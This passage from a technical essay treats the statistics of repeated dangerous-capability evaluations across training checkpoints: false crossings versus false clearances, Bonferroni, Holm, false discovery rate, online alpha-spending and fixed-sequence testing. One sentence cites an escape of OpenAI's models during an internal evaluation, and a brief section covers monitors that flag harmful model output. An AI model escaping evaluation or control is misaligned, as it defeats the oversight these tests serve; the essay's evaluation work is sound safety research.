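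Reusing the same tasks therefore lowers the chance of at least one false crossing, from 44% to 23% at a correlation of 0.5, but makes a lasting crossing about twelve times as likely to be missed. The lower false-crossing figure doesn't mean the test has improved. A developer who drew 100 new tasks for each checkpoint would make the errors independent and be much more likely to catch a real crossing. However, good tasks for testing dangerous capabilities are expensive to write, and scores from different sets are harder to compare.

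### Two crossings in a row

A developer might try to avoid false crossings by acting only when two checkpoints in a row reach the trigger. If errors are independent, the probability that two given 50% checkpoints both reach it is 0.028², or about 0.08%. Twenty checkpoints form 19 neighboring pairs, so the chance that at least one pair crosses is about 1.5%.

This rule makes real crossings much harder to detect. A checkpoint exactly at the threshold reaches the trigger 54% of the time, so two in a row both reach it only 30% of the time. The chance that all six tests miss a lasting crossing at checkpoint 15 rises from 1% to 26%. The table compares this rule with three others. It assumes independent errors, and its last two columns count only crossings from checkpoint 15 onward.

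| Rule for acting | False alarm in 20 checkpoints at 50% | Lasting crossing escapes six checkpoints | Average number of checkpoints until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 44% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Any two crossings | 11% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Two crossings in a row | 1.5% | 26% | 5.2 |
| One crossing, confirmed by a second test of the same checkpoint | 1.6% | 12% | 3.4 |

The last rule is better than waiting for two crossings in a row. It protects nearly as well against false alarms, and the developer can confirm a crossing at once instead of waiting for the next checkpoint. It also adds few tests, because the developer runs a second one only after a crossing, which happens an average of 0.57 times among 20 checkpoints at 50%.

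These figures hold only if the second test uses new tasks. If a 50% checkpoint crosses falsely and the developer reruns it on the same tasks, an easy set raises its score again. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the rerun would also cross about 13% of the time, not 2.8%. Shared tasks also raise the false-alarm rate of the two-in-a-row rule from 1.5% to about 4%.

Averaging several runs of each checkpoint on the same tasks involves a similar trade-off between false and missed crossings. If the developer in the same example runs each checkpoint four times and compares the average with the trigger of 60, the chance of at least one false crossing among 20 checkpoints drops from 28% to about 3%. But the chance of missing a lasting crossing rises from about 8% to 21% (assuming a checkpoint at the threshold solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 30%). It rises because averaging removes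 most of the random variation in responses that gave each later test a new chance to catch a crossing the first had missed. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer would also have to lower the trigger score.

These escape rates and delays apply to a model that stops improving exactly at the threshold. If its true success rate reached 65% instead, a single test would detect it 88% of the time, and even the rule requiring two crossings in a row would fail to detect it over six checkpoints less than 1% of the time. The choice of rule therefore matters most for models that stay close to the threshold.

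## Which error should be controlled, and over which tests?

Waiting for two crossings in a row prevents most false alarms but misses more real crossings. Corrections for multiple testing involve a similar tradeoff. They require stronger evidence for any rejection, which limits how often a series of tests falsely rejects the null hypothesis. Whether this makes a developer safer depends on which claim it chose as the null hypothesis.

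### The choice of null hypothesis

In the running example, the null hypothesis is that a checkpoint is below the threshold, so a false rejection is a false crossing. A developer that wants to avoid false crossings over 20 tests could raise the trigger score from 60 to 65. If every checkpoint has a true success rate of 50%, this lowers the chance of at least one false crossing from 44% to 3.5%. But a checkpoint exactly at the threshold would then score below the trigger 82% of the time, instead of 46%.

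A more cautious developer assumes that each checkpoint is at or above the threshold until a test shows otherwise. Rejecting this null hypothesis means clearing the checkpoint, so the main concern is a *false clearance*, which means wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis and missing a crossing. At a 5% level, the developer clears a checkpoint that solves 51 or fewer of the 100 tasks, because a checkpoint with a true rate of 60% scores that low only 4.2% of the time. The test clears a checkpoint with a true rate of 50% only 62% of the time, and otherwise the checkpoint gets safeguards it doesn't need.

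| Tasks solved | If the null is "below the threshold" | If the null is "at or above the threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 51 | No crossing | Cleared |
| 52 to 59 | No crossing | Not cleared |
| 60 to 100 | Crossing | Not cleared |

The choice changes the developer's action only for scores from 52 to 59, but such scores are common. A checkpoint with a true rate of 50% scores in that range 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% does so 41% of the time. A score of 55 is almost equally likely at either rate, so although it fails to show that the checkpoint is dangerous, it is not evidence that the checkpoint is safe.

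Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects. In *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) call it spurious to run a test in the hope of confirming its null hypothesis, and they consider this typical of safety comparisons between a new treatment and a standard one. They suggest equivalence testing, in which the researcher has to show that any difference is acceptably small. A developer that hopes its model is below a threshold is in the same position.

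### Clearing one checkpoint or clearing them all

Suppose that all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 60% and that the test errors are independent. The chance that at least one checkpoint scores 51 or lower is 1 − (1 − 0.042)^20, or about 58%. If the developer decided beforehand which checkpoint to release, the other 19 results don't matter and the chance of a false clearance is still 4.2%. But if it may release whichever checkpoint passes, there is a 58% chance that it can release a dangerous model with a passing result. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint correlates the errors, which reduces this chance to about 30% if the correlation is 0.5.

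Correction for multiple testing is warranted here. If the developer clears only checkpoints that solve 45 or fewer tasks, the chance of any false clearance among the 20 checkpoints falls to 3.4%. But a checkpoint with a true solve rate of 50% is then cleared only 18% of the time.

A developer could instead require every checkpoint to pass, and this rule needs no correction for multiple testing. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) proved the general result, now known as the intersection–union principle. His example is upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. If a buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, the chance of accepting a substandard fabric is at most 5%.

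If at least one checkpoint, say number 15, is at or above the threshold, that checkpoint passes at most 5% of the time. The series passes only if all 20 checkpoints pass, so it can't pass more often than number 15 does, whether or not the errors are independent. The risk of wrongly passing the series is greatest when one checkpoint is just at the threshold and the rest are so weak that they are sure to pass. In the running example, that risk is 4.2%.

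Under this rule, a series of harmless checkpoints can easily fail. If all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 50% and the errors are independent, the whole series passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the true rate is 40%, it passes 82% of the time. Using a larger test helps far more than changing the rule. With 400 tasks, the developer can stay within the 5% level while clearing any checkpoint that solves 223 or fewer, and 20 checkpoints with a true rate of 50% would all pass about 83% of the time.

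A developer that adds safeguards when any checkpoint reaches 60 is already using a rule of this kind, since it continues without safeguards only if every checkpoint scores 59 or lower. If one checkpoint is at the threshold, the chance that no checkpoint triggers safeguards is at most 46%, however many others the developer tests. Raising the trigger to 65 to correct for false crossings increases that limit to 82%.

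### Should the developer correct at all?

Drug regulation provides the best precedent for controlling the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection. According to *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023), regulators typically limit this rate to 2.5% for one-sided tests of a trial's main outcomes. *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) explains that, without a correction, a useless treatment would win approval about 23% of the time if it only had to beat a placebo on any one of five roughly independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level.

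The null hypothesis in these trials is that the drug doesn't work, so the correction protects patients from the company that wants to sell it. For an AI developer, the corresponding error is a false clearance, so the analogy with drug trials supports controlling false clearances. Correcting for false crossings instead makes it easier to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

Rothman (1990), an epidemiologist, rejected routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. He noted that the chance of rejecting one particular true null hypothesis stays at 5% whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. Correction reduces false findings but makes researchers miss more real ones. He also objected that correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains everything in the data, a premise he thought no empirical scientist should accept. Perneger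 (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that the meaning of a finding shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researcher ran.

Rothman's objection to the universal null hypothesis is weak here because every checkpoint early in training may well be below the threshold. Frane also notes that the family-wise error rate can nearly double when only two of the null hypotheses are true, so the problem doesn't depend on all of them being true. Rothman's argument about missed findings is much stronger. If a missed crossing could be catastrophic, a developer has little reason to make crossings harder to detect to avoid some false alarms.

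Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, defends a narrower position, using the example of a researcher who tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. If the researcher will claim a difference in attitudes to science when any one of the three tests is significant, a correction is necessary because there are three chances to make that claim wrongly. If the researcher draws a separate conclusion about each subject, each conclusion rests on one test and needs no correction. Rubin calls it inconsistent to correct for the joint claim and then make only the separate ones, because the correction needlessly reduces statistical power.

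On this view, a developer could test 20 checkpoints, draw 20 separate conclusions and release the one that passed, without a correction. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the same loophole in drug testing. A company tests three doses, finds a significant effect only for the third, says it was testing three separate hypotheses all along, and markets the third dose. Hoffmann and colleagues would require a correction because the company singled out that dose for its significant result, so the error rate that matters is that of the whole procedure, including the selection. The 4.2% chance of a false clearance is correct for any checkpoint named in advance, but not for one the developer picked because it passed.

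Researchers also disagree about what they can conclude from a corrected result. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) maintains that family-wise control supports only a conclusion about the family as a whole, not about any one hypothesis in it. Frane calls a similar claim by Perneger false. The standard Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false rejection even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so a researcher can reject specific hypotheses. Frane is right about the mathematics. With a trigger of 65, the chance that at least one of the 50% checkpoints crosses is at most 3.5%, no matter which of the 20 checkpoints, or how many, are at 50%, so the developer can draw a conclusion about the specific checkpoint that crossed.

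### Controlling the share of false results

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a less strict target, the *false discovery rate*. This is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero when there are no rejections. It equals the family-wise error rate when all the null hypotheses are true, because every rejection is then false, but it can be much lower when some null hypotheses are false.

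Suppose again that the first 14 checkpoints have a true rate of 50% and the last six have 60%. With a trigger of 60 and independent errors, 33% of series contain a false crossing. But most crossings come from the last six checkpoints, so the false discovery rate is about 10%.

The gain in power can be important. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed 15 comparisons of events such as deaths and bleeding from a trial of two heart attack treatments. With the family-wise error rate held at 5%, the Bonferroni correction supported only three differences. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% added a fourth, the lower death rate.

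Controlling the false discovery rate suits a developer that is choosing checkpoints for closer examination and can tolerate a few wasted examinations, but not many. Zhao and colleagues describe an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real, at the 5% level and with 80% power. The analyst will find about 13, and roughly 40% of them will be false. But they also point out that the standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate requires all the results before any of them can be judged, and a developer can't wait for checkpoint 20 before deciding whether checkpoint 3 needs safeguards.

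The false discovery rate is a poor target for clearances because a developer could weaken the standard by adding easy tests. Suppose a developer tests 19 early checkpoints that are so weak they always pass, and one dangerous checkpoint. Even if the developer clears the dangerous checkpoint every time, only one clearance in 20 is false, so the false discovery rate is exactly 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would not clear the dangerous checkpoint every time, but would still test that checkpoint at the full 5% level, as though the developer had tested nothing else. A Bonferroni correction would test it at 0.25%.

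Benjamini and Hochberg themselves consider family-wise control important when one error is enough to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is choosing a single treatment from among those that beat the standard one, which closely resembles choosing a checkpoint to release. If a developer clears twenty checkpoints and releases the only dangerous one, the nineteen correct clearances do not protect the public.

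### Setting the level by the costs of the errors

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, criticize both routine correction and the refusal to correct. In their view, every method that ends in a decision assumes something about how harmful each kind of error is, even if its users don't say so. The Bonferroni correction makes sense only if real effects are very rare and a false positive is far more harmful than a false negative. At a threshold for catastrophic capabilities, where a positive result means that the model is dangerous, a false negative does far more harm than a false positive.

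The costs can determine the trigger score directly. Suppose a developer believes before the test that a checkpoint has a 10% chance of having a true rate of 60% and a 90% chance of having 50%. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, it should treat the threshold as crossed whenever

P(60% given the score) × cost of a missed crossing > P(50% given the score) × cost of a false crossing

Each additional solved task multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, so the condition gives an exact trigger for each ratio of losses.

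| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false one | Best trigger score | Chance of a false crossing at 50% | Chance of a missed crossing at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 61 | 1.8% | 54% |
| 10 times | 55 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 times | 50 | 54% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 times | 44 | 90% | 0.04% |

Under these assumptions, a trigger of 60 is best only if a missed crossing is between about 1.2 and 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If the initial chance of danger were 1% instead of 10%, each trigger in the table would be six tasks higher.

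The number of tests does not appear in the calculation. Other checkpoints matter because they provide evidence about this one. For example, a high score from the previous checkpoint makes danger more likely. Greenland and Hofman therefore favor models that pool information from related tests. The calculation also simplifies by treating the harm from errors at each checkpoint separately. A second false crossing does little further harm once safeguards are in place, while a missed crossing does more harm the longer it lasts.

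A false crossing leads to unnecessary safeguards, which can usually be removed, whereas a missed crossing could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, which cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 include filters that look for help with weapons, which sometimes block legitimate requests and use additional computing power. Anthropic said it might turn the safeguards off if it determined that the model was below the threshold.

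The harm from a missed crossing is much harder to quantify. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They do this calculation for cyberattacks, using many assumed values, but find the evidence on biological weapons too thin for a numerical threshold. The relative harm of the two errors is therefore most uncertain in one of the domains where a missed crossing could do the most harm.

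Anterola and colleagues also adjust the expected harm for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to trusted users reduces it, and publishing the model's weights can increase it. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety for a release candidate than for a checkpoint that will stay inside the company. However, the escape of OpenAI's models during an internal evaluation shows that a miss on an internal checkpoint can also cause harm.

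When errors are serious, the guarantee also shouldn't depend on a lucky draw of tasks. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, a set that by chance contains 55 hard ones raises the chance of a false clearance from 4.2% to about 8% for a checkpoint at the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, face a similar problem with monitors that raise an alarm when a language model produces harmful text. They use a sample of labeled examples to set the alarm level, and can limit either false alarms or missed detections. The limit can hold on average over possible samples or, more strictly, for all but a small share of them. They recommend the stricter version when a single violation would be serious and enough examples are available.

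### Which tests belong to the family?

Correcting for multiple tests requires deciding which tests to count together as a family, and statisticians disagree about how to do this. In *Authors’ reply to ‘Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs’*, Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019) argue that the standard theory of error rates gives no way to distinguish a relevant family from an irrelevant one. Critics of correction sometimes ask why the family shouldn't include every test in a researcher's career. Frane replies that treating each test in isolation is also extreme, and describes the choice as "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary". Greenland and Hofman hold that the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis.

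Hoffmann and colleagues offer a more practical rule, which is that tests belong to one family if the researcher would emphasize some of them more because they were significant. They apply it to a mouse experiment with 96 possible comparisons. Many of these involve a treatment already known to work, or results that would be biologically implausible on their own. Only eight could become main findings if significant, so the researchers need to correct for eight tests.

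For a developer, the equivalent question is whether one favorable result could determine what it does, regardless of the other results. The answer differs between the kinds of repetition:

- **Checkpoints** belong to one family if the developer may release any that passes. If it will release only the final one, earlier results are not additional chances to clear it.
- **Variants** follow the same rule. A developer that tests five versions with different safeguards and releases whichever passes has five chances of a false clearance. A helpful-only variant that it tests only to reveal dangerous abilities does not add a chance, because a low score from that variant would not clear the others.
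- **Reruns** belong to the family if the developer keeps testing until the checkpoint passes. With three attempts on new tasks, a checkpoint at the threshold has a 12% chance of passing at least once. If the developer plans three runs and uses their average, they form a single test, with a cutoff that suits the average.
- **Risk domains** need no correction for false clearances if the model must pass in all of them. False crossings do accumulate if a crossing in any domain leads to the same safeguards. With three independent domains and a 2.8% chance in each, the total is about 8%.
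- **Prompts and tools** belong to the family if the developer may choose the result that clears the model. If it clears the model only when the score is low with every prompt and tool, it needs no correction.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has weaknesses: emphasis is open to interpretation, and researchers can convince themselves afterwards that they always intended to focus on a particular result. Preregistration helps with this. They also mention that researchers could split a study into several papers to avoid a correction, and a developer could similarly spread its checkpoints over several reports. A regulator that worries about a false clearance by any company would need a wider family of tests than a single company would.

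### The best of many elicitation settings

To find out what a model can do, a developer should try many prompts, tools and token budgets and look for the highest success rate, since a determined attacker will also look for settings that work well. If a checkpoint's true success rate is 50% with each of nine settings and 60% with a tenth, the relevant rate is 60%, because the threshold concerns what someone could get the model to do. Averaging over the ten settings would give 51% and understate the risk.

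The developer was right to look for the highest true rate, but chance tends to push the highest observed score above it. If all ten settings have a true rate of 50%, the best score still averages about 58%, as it does for ten independent checkpoints.

To separate luck from ability, the developer can rerun the winning setting on new tasks and use only the new score. If the setting won by luck, the new score will average 50% and have a 2.8% chance of reaching 60%. If the setting really raises the checkpoint's success rate to 60%, the new score will average 60%. The tasks have to be new because the old ones may happen to suit that setting. The international network's advice to reserve some tasks for the final score serves the same purpose.

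A fresh rerun can also miss the best setting. In the example with nine settings at 50% and one at 60%, the 60% setting gets the highest score only about two times in three, and the rest of the time the developer reruns a weaker one. The rerun score therefore averages about 57%, below the checkpoint's true ability of 60%, while the highest score in the first round averages about 61%. If missed crossings are the greater danger, the developer should rerun several leading settings, or use more tasks in the first round so that the best setting is more likely to score highest.

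## How can the error be controlled when every test has a fixed size?

A developer can limit the errors in a series of tests without changing the number of tasks in each one, by making the tests stricter or by choosing their order carefully. Most procedures for this use the *p-value*, which is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a checkpoint is below the threshold, with a true success rate of 50%. Solving 60 of 100 tasks then gives a p-value of 2.8%, and solving 65 gives 0.18%. The developer rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than the significance level.

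### Dividing the error between the tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally between the tests. To keep the chance of any false crossing among 20 checkpoints at or below 5%, the developer tests each one at a level of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. A score of 64 has a p-value of 0.33%, just above that level, so the trigger score rises from 60 to 65. The guarantee comes from the union bound, so it holds however the tests depend on one another, as Valentin notes when applying the correction to safety checks on forecasting systems. A developer can therefore give every checkpoint the same tasks.

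Because scores are whole numbers, the correction is a little stricter than necessary. A 50% checkpoint has a 0.176% chance of solving 65 or more tasks, rather than 0.25%, so the same trigger would cover up to 28 checkpoints.

A checkpoint with a true success rate of 60% reaches the higher, corrected trigger only 18% of the time. If the model reaches 60% at checkpoint 15 and stays there, all six tests from then on miss it in 31% of series, compared with 1% under the uncorrected trigger (assuming independent errors). More tasks per checkpoint would solve this. With 400 tasks, the corrected trigger is 229 successes, and a 60% checkpoint reaches it 88% of the time. With 496 tasks and a trigger of 280, the chance that a single test misses such a checkpoint falls just below 5%.

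If the errors are independent, the developer can calculate the exact level instead of relying on the union bound. This is the Šidák correction. It sets the chance of at least one false crossing to 5% and solves for the level *a* of each test:

1 − (1 − a)^20 = 0.05, so a = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) = 0.256%

The level is barely higher than Bonferroni's 0.25%, and the trigger score is still 65.

Both corrections assume that the p-values are right. They will be too low if the tasks come in clusters, such as several questions about the same laboratory protocol, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the correct standard error was on average between 1.4 and 2.1 times the one that ignores clusters. In the running example, a factor of 1.4 would raise the standard error from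 5 points to 7. A 50% checkpoint would then reach 65% about 1.9% of the time, and the chance of at least one false crossing among 20 independent tests would be about 32%, despite the correction.

### Ranking the results

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni by relaxing the level after each rejection. The developer ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th lowest of m p-values with

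α / (m − k + 1)

It rejects null hypotheses in that order and stops at the first p-value that is too high. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models that edit program code, applies this rule to families of up to 15 tests.

Suppose the three best of the 20 checkpoints score 68, 65 and 64. The first p-value is 0.02%, below 0.05/20 = 0.25%, so the developer rejects. The second is 0.18%, below 0.05/19 = 0.26%, so the developer rejects again. The third is 0.33%, above 0.05/18 = 0.28%, so the procedure stops. Bonferroni gives the same result. A score of 64 counts as a crossing only if at least five other checkpoints have already crossed, and a score of 63 only if at least twelve have.

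A developer can't apply this rule during training because, like Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, it requires all the results at once. The developer could use a trigger of 65 during training and apply Holm's procedure afterwards, which might add crossings but would never remove any. However, the added crossings would rarely matter. Holm compares the lowest p-value with the same 0.25% as Bonferroni, so the two procedures always agree on whether the series contains any crossing. If the first crossing already leads the developer to add safeguards for the rest of training, finding more crossings afterwards wouldn't change that decision.

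### Taking advantage of correlation

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible relationship between the errors. When checkpoints share tasks, their errors tend to occur together, and a lower trigger gives the same protection. A *max-statistic bootstrap* estimates how much lower it can be:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep the results of all 20 checkpoints on each drawn task.
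2. Calculate each checkpoint's score on the drawn tasks, subtract its actual score, and divide by its standard error. What remains is luck.
3. Record the largest of the 20 values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the value that the largest one exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

This value is the number of standard errors by which a score has to exceed 50%. Each draw keeps the checkpoints' results on a task together, which preserves the correlation between them. In the running example, the trigger falls from 65 to 64 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 63 if it is 0.7. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 60% reaches a trigger of 64 24% of the time and a trigger of 63 31% of the time, compared with 18% for a trigger of 65.

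Like Holm's procedure, the bootstrap needs results from all checkpoints. A developer could estimate the correlation from an earlier training run and set the trigger in advance, but the guarantee would depend on the new run having a similar correlation.

A correction that ignores the correlation can still keep the error rate close to its target. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions, with a correlation of 0.5. Without a correction, at least one of the six pairwise comparisons gave a false positive in 19.2% of simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected if the tests were independent. With Bonferroni, the rate was 4.2%, fairly close to the 5% target.

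### How do the corrections compare in small evaluations?

The most detailed comparison for AI evaluations comes from the September 2026 study by Arawjo, which accompanies evalstats, a free software package for analyzing test results. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 1,000 items in which 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems answered the same questions, and compared every pair of systems. The scores were pass/fail results, fractions between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. For each combination of conditions, he ran 500 simulations of eleven ways to handle the p-values, including no correction. He measured how often each gave at least one false positive, and how often it found the best system to be significantly different from all the others. These are his averages for pass/fail results at the 5% level:

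| Correction | At least one false positive | Best system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Max-statistic bootstrap | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Romano–Wolf applies the max-statistic bootstrap in steps, leaving out the comparisons it has already rejected. Westfall–Young also uses resampling but ran much more slowly, and its false-positive rate was 6.9% with 50 items. Benjamini–Hochberg identified the best system most often, but it controls the false discovery rate, not the family-wise error rate.

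Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more and Shaffer's procedure for smaller tests. He also prefers Shaffer's when any system has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, because Romano–Wolf can then give too many false positives. In a check on real benchmark results, Romano–Wolf's false-positive rate was 7.8% with 10 items, above the permitted 5%, and 2.5% with 30. Bonferroni was too conservative in the simulations, where its rate was only 0.2% with 15 items and 3.8% even with 1,000.

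For a developer with a fixed threshold, the choice of procedure matters even less than the table suggests. Shaffer's procedure gains its advantage over Holm's from logical connections between pairwise comparisons. If systems A and B differ, for example, C cannot be equal to both. Comparisons of checkpoints with a fixed threshold have no such connections, so the two procedures give the same result. Among the methods in the table that control the family-wise error rate, the best and worst differ by about 2 percentage points in how often they identify the best system. By contrast, going from 100 to 400 tasks in the running example raises the power of a Bonferroni test from 18% to 88%.

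Arawjo also compared four ways to widen confidence intervals so that, in 95% of evaluations, every interval is correct. He recommends the Šidák correction, whose average coverage was at least 95% for every type of data and test size, though coverage fell to 89.7% in its worst condition. The max-statistic bootstrap was much less reliable for pass/fail results, and in one condition all its intervals were correct in only 3.3% of simulations. The Šidák intervals were 5% narrower than Bonferroni's for pass/fail results and 9% narrower for ratings. The two corrections use almost the same significance level for each interval, and the small difference in level could explain a gap of well under 1%, so most of the gap must have another cause.

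### When the number of checkpoints is unknown

A developer may not know in advance how long training will last or how many checkpoints it will test, and without that number it can't apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. An *online* procedure decides on each checkpoint as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. The simplest is *alpha-spending*, which assigns part of the 5% to each test. The parts can be unequal, but their sum can't exceed 5%, even if testing goes on forever. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) describes alpha-spending as an online version of a weighted Bonferroni correction, and the same union bound proves that it works for tests with any kind of dependence.

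Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use a schedule in which the level falls with the square of the test's position. For checkpoint i it is

0.05 × 6/(π²i²)

The factor 6/π² makes the levels add up to 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Zhao and colleagues mention an alternative that halves the level at every test, starting from 2.5%.

| Checkpoint | Level, inverse-square schedule | Trigger | Chance that a 60% checkpoint reaches it | Trigger if the level halves each time |
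|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 60 | 54% | 61 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 63 | 31% | 62 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 66 | 13% | 66 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 68 | 6% | 70 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 70 | 2.5% | 77 |

If the model reaches 60% at checkpoint 15 and stays there, the inverse-square schedule misses it on all six remaining tests in about 81% of series. Halving is even worse at the end, because a 60% checkpoint solves the required 77 tasks only about once in 4,000 attempts.

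Both schedules suit this problem poorly because they use most of the budget at the start of training, when the model is least likely to have crossed the threshold. A developer that expects at least 20 checkpoints can instead assign 0.2% to each of the first 20, which uses 4% in total, and keep 1% for any that follow. The trigger for the first 20 is then 65, the same as with Bonferroni.

Later methods recover some of the lost power. *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control* (2023) points out that other procedures can improve on alpha-spending in every situation, although many of the improvements are small. Tian and Ramdas proposed one of the more powerful alternatives, called ADDIS-Spending. Under this method, a test doesn't use up a step of the schedule if its p-value is very high, because the null hypothesis then looks clearly true, or if it is low enough to suggest that the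 null hypothesis is false. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) gives the level as

α(τ − λ)γ_t

τ is the limit above which a p-value counts as very high, and λ is the limit at or below which it counts as low. The γ values form the schedule and add up to 1, and t is one more than the number of earlier p-values that fell between the two limits. The factor τ − λ lowers every level to compensate for tests with very high or low p-values, which don't advance the schedule.

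In the running example, let τ be 0.54 and λ be 0.24, and let γ follow the inverse-square schedule. Only scores from 50 to 54 then use up a step. If the first 14 checkpoints have a true rate of 40%, then in about 70% of series none of them uses a step. In those series, checkpoint 15 has a trigger of 63, compared with 69 under ordinary alpha-spending. If its true rate is 60%, it reaches the trigger 31% of the time rather than 4%. If the first 14 checkpoints have a true rate of 50%, about five of them use a step and the trigger is typically 68, so the developer gains very little.

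The larger problem is that ADDIS-Spending requires independent p-values. Tian and Ramdas extended it to p-values that depend only on nearby ones in the sequence, but when every checkpoint is tested on the same tasks, all the p-values depend on one another. A developer would therefore have to draw new tasks for each checkpoint. The method also fails if the developer tests each checkpoint in several stages, according to *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*.

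Tian and Ramdas also tried online fallback, which passes the significance level of a rejected hypothesis on to later tests and is valid under any dependence between tests. In their simulations it was noticeably better than alpha-spending only when the false null hypotheses came at the start of the sequence. It is therefore poorly suited to detecting crossings, which are most likely towards the end of training. The order is more favourable if the null hypothesis is instead that each checkpoint is dangerous, because the false nulls are then the ones for the weak early checkpoints.

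### Clearing checkpoints in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* makes full use of that order. The null hypothesis is now the cautious one, that the checkpoint is at or above the threshold, and rejecting it clears the checkpoint. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use the procedure in a similar way to find settings of a machine-learning system that keep its risk acceptably low. There too, the null hypothesis is that the risk is too high. The developer does the following:

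1. Fix the order before seeing any results. The order of training is a natural choice, because it usually puts the weakest checkpoints first.
2. Test the first checkpoint at the full 5% level. With 100 tasks, this means clearing it if it solves 51 or fewer.
3. If the checkpoint is cleared, test the next one in the same way.
4. At the first checkpoint that isn't cleared, stop. No later checkpoint in the sequence can be cleared.

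The developer doesn't divide the 5% between the tests, yet the chance of any false clearance in the whole sequence is still at most 5%. To see why, call the first checkpoint in the order that really is at or above the threshold checkpoint k. If there isn't one, no false clearance can occur. If there is, every checkpoint before k is below the threshold, so clearing those is correct. To clear k or any dangerous checkpoint after it, the developer first has to clear k, because otherwise the procedure stops there. Therefore

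P(any false clearance) ≤ P(checkpoint k solves 51 or fewer) ≤ 4.2% < 5%

The guarantee doesn't require independent errors, steadily rising ability, or a known number of checkpoints. But if ability rises and falls, a strong early checkpoint may stop the procedure and leave weaker later ones uncleared.

The main drawback is that harmless checkpoints can also stop the procedure. If every checkpoint has a true rate of 50%, each has only a 62% chance of passing its test, and the developer clears an average of 1.6 before stopping. The developer clears the third checkpoint in 24% of series and the fourth in 15%. With the Bonferroni cutoff of 45, each checkpoint has an 18% chance of being cleared, wherever it comes in the sequence. Fixed-sequence testing is therefore better for the first three checkpoints and worse from the fourth onward. It does much better when the early checkpoints are clearly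 weak, since a checkpoint with a true rate of 40% is cleared 99% of the time.

A developer whose procedure stops at a harmless checkpoint will be tempted to continue, thinking the result was probably bad luck, but continuing breaks the guarantee. Suppose checkpoints 15 to 20 have a true rate of 60%, all earlier checkpoints are weak enough to pass, and the errors are independent. If the developer stops at the first failure, the chance of a false clearance is 4.2%. If it ignores one failure, it could also falsely clear checkpoint 16, which raises the chance to 0.042 + 0.958 × 0.042, or about 8%. If it ignores every failure and tests all six, the chance is 23%.

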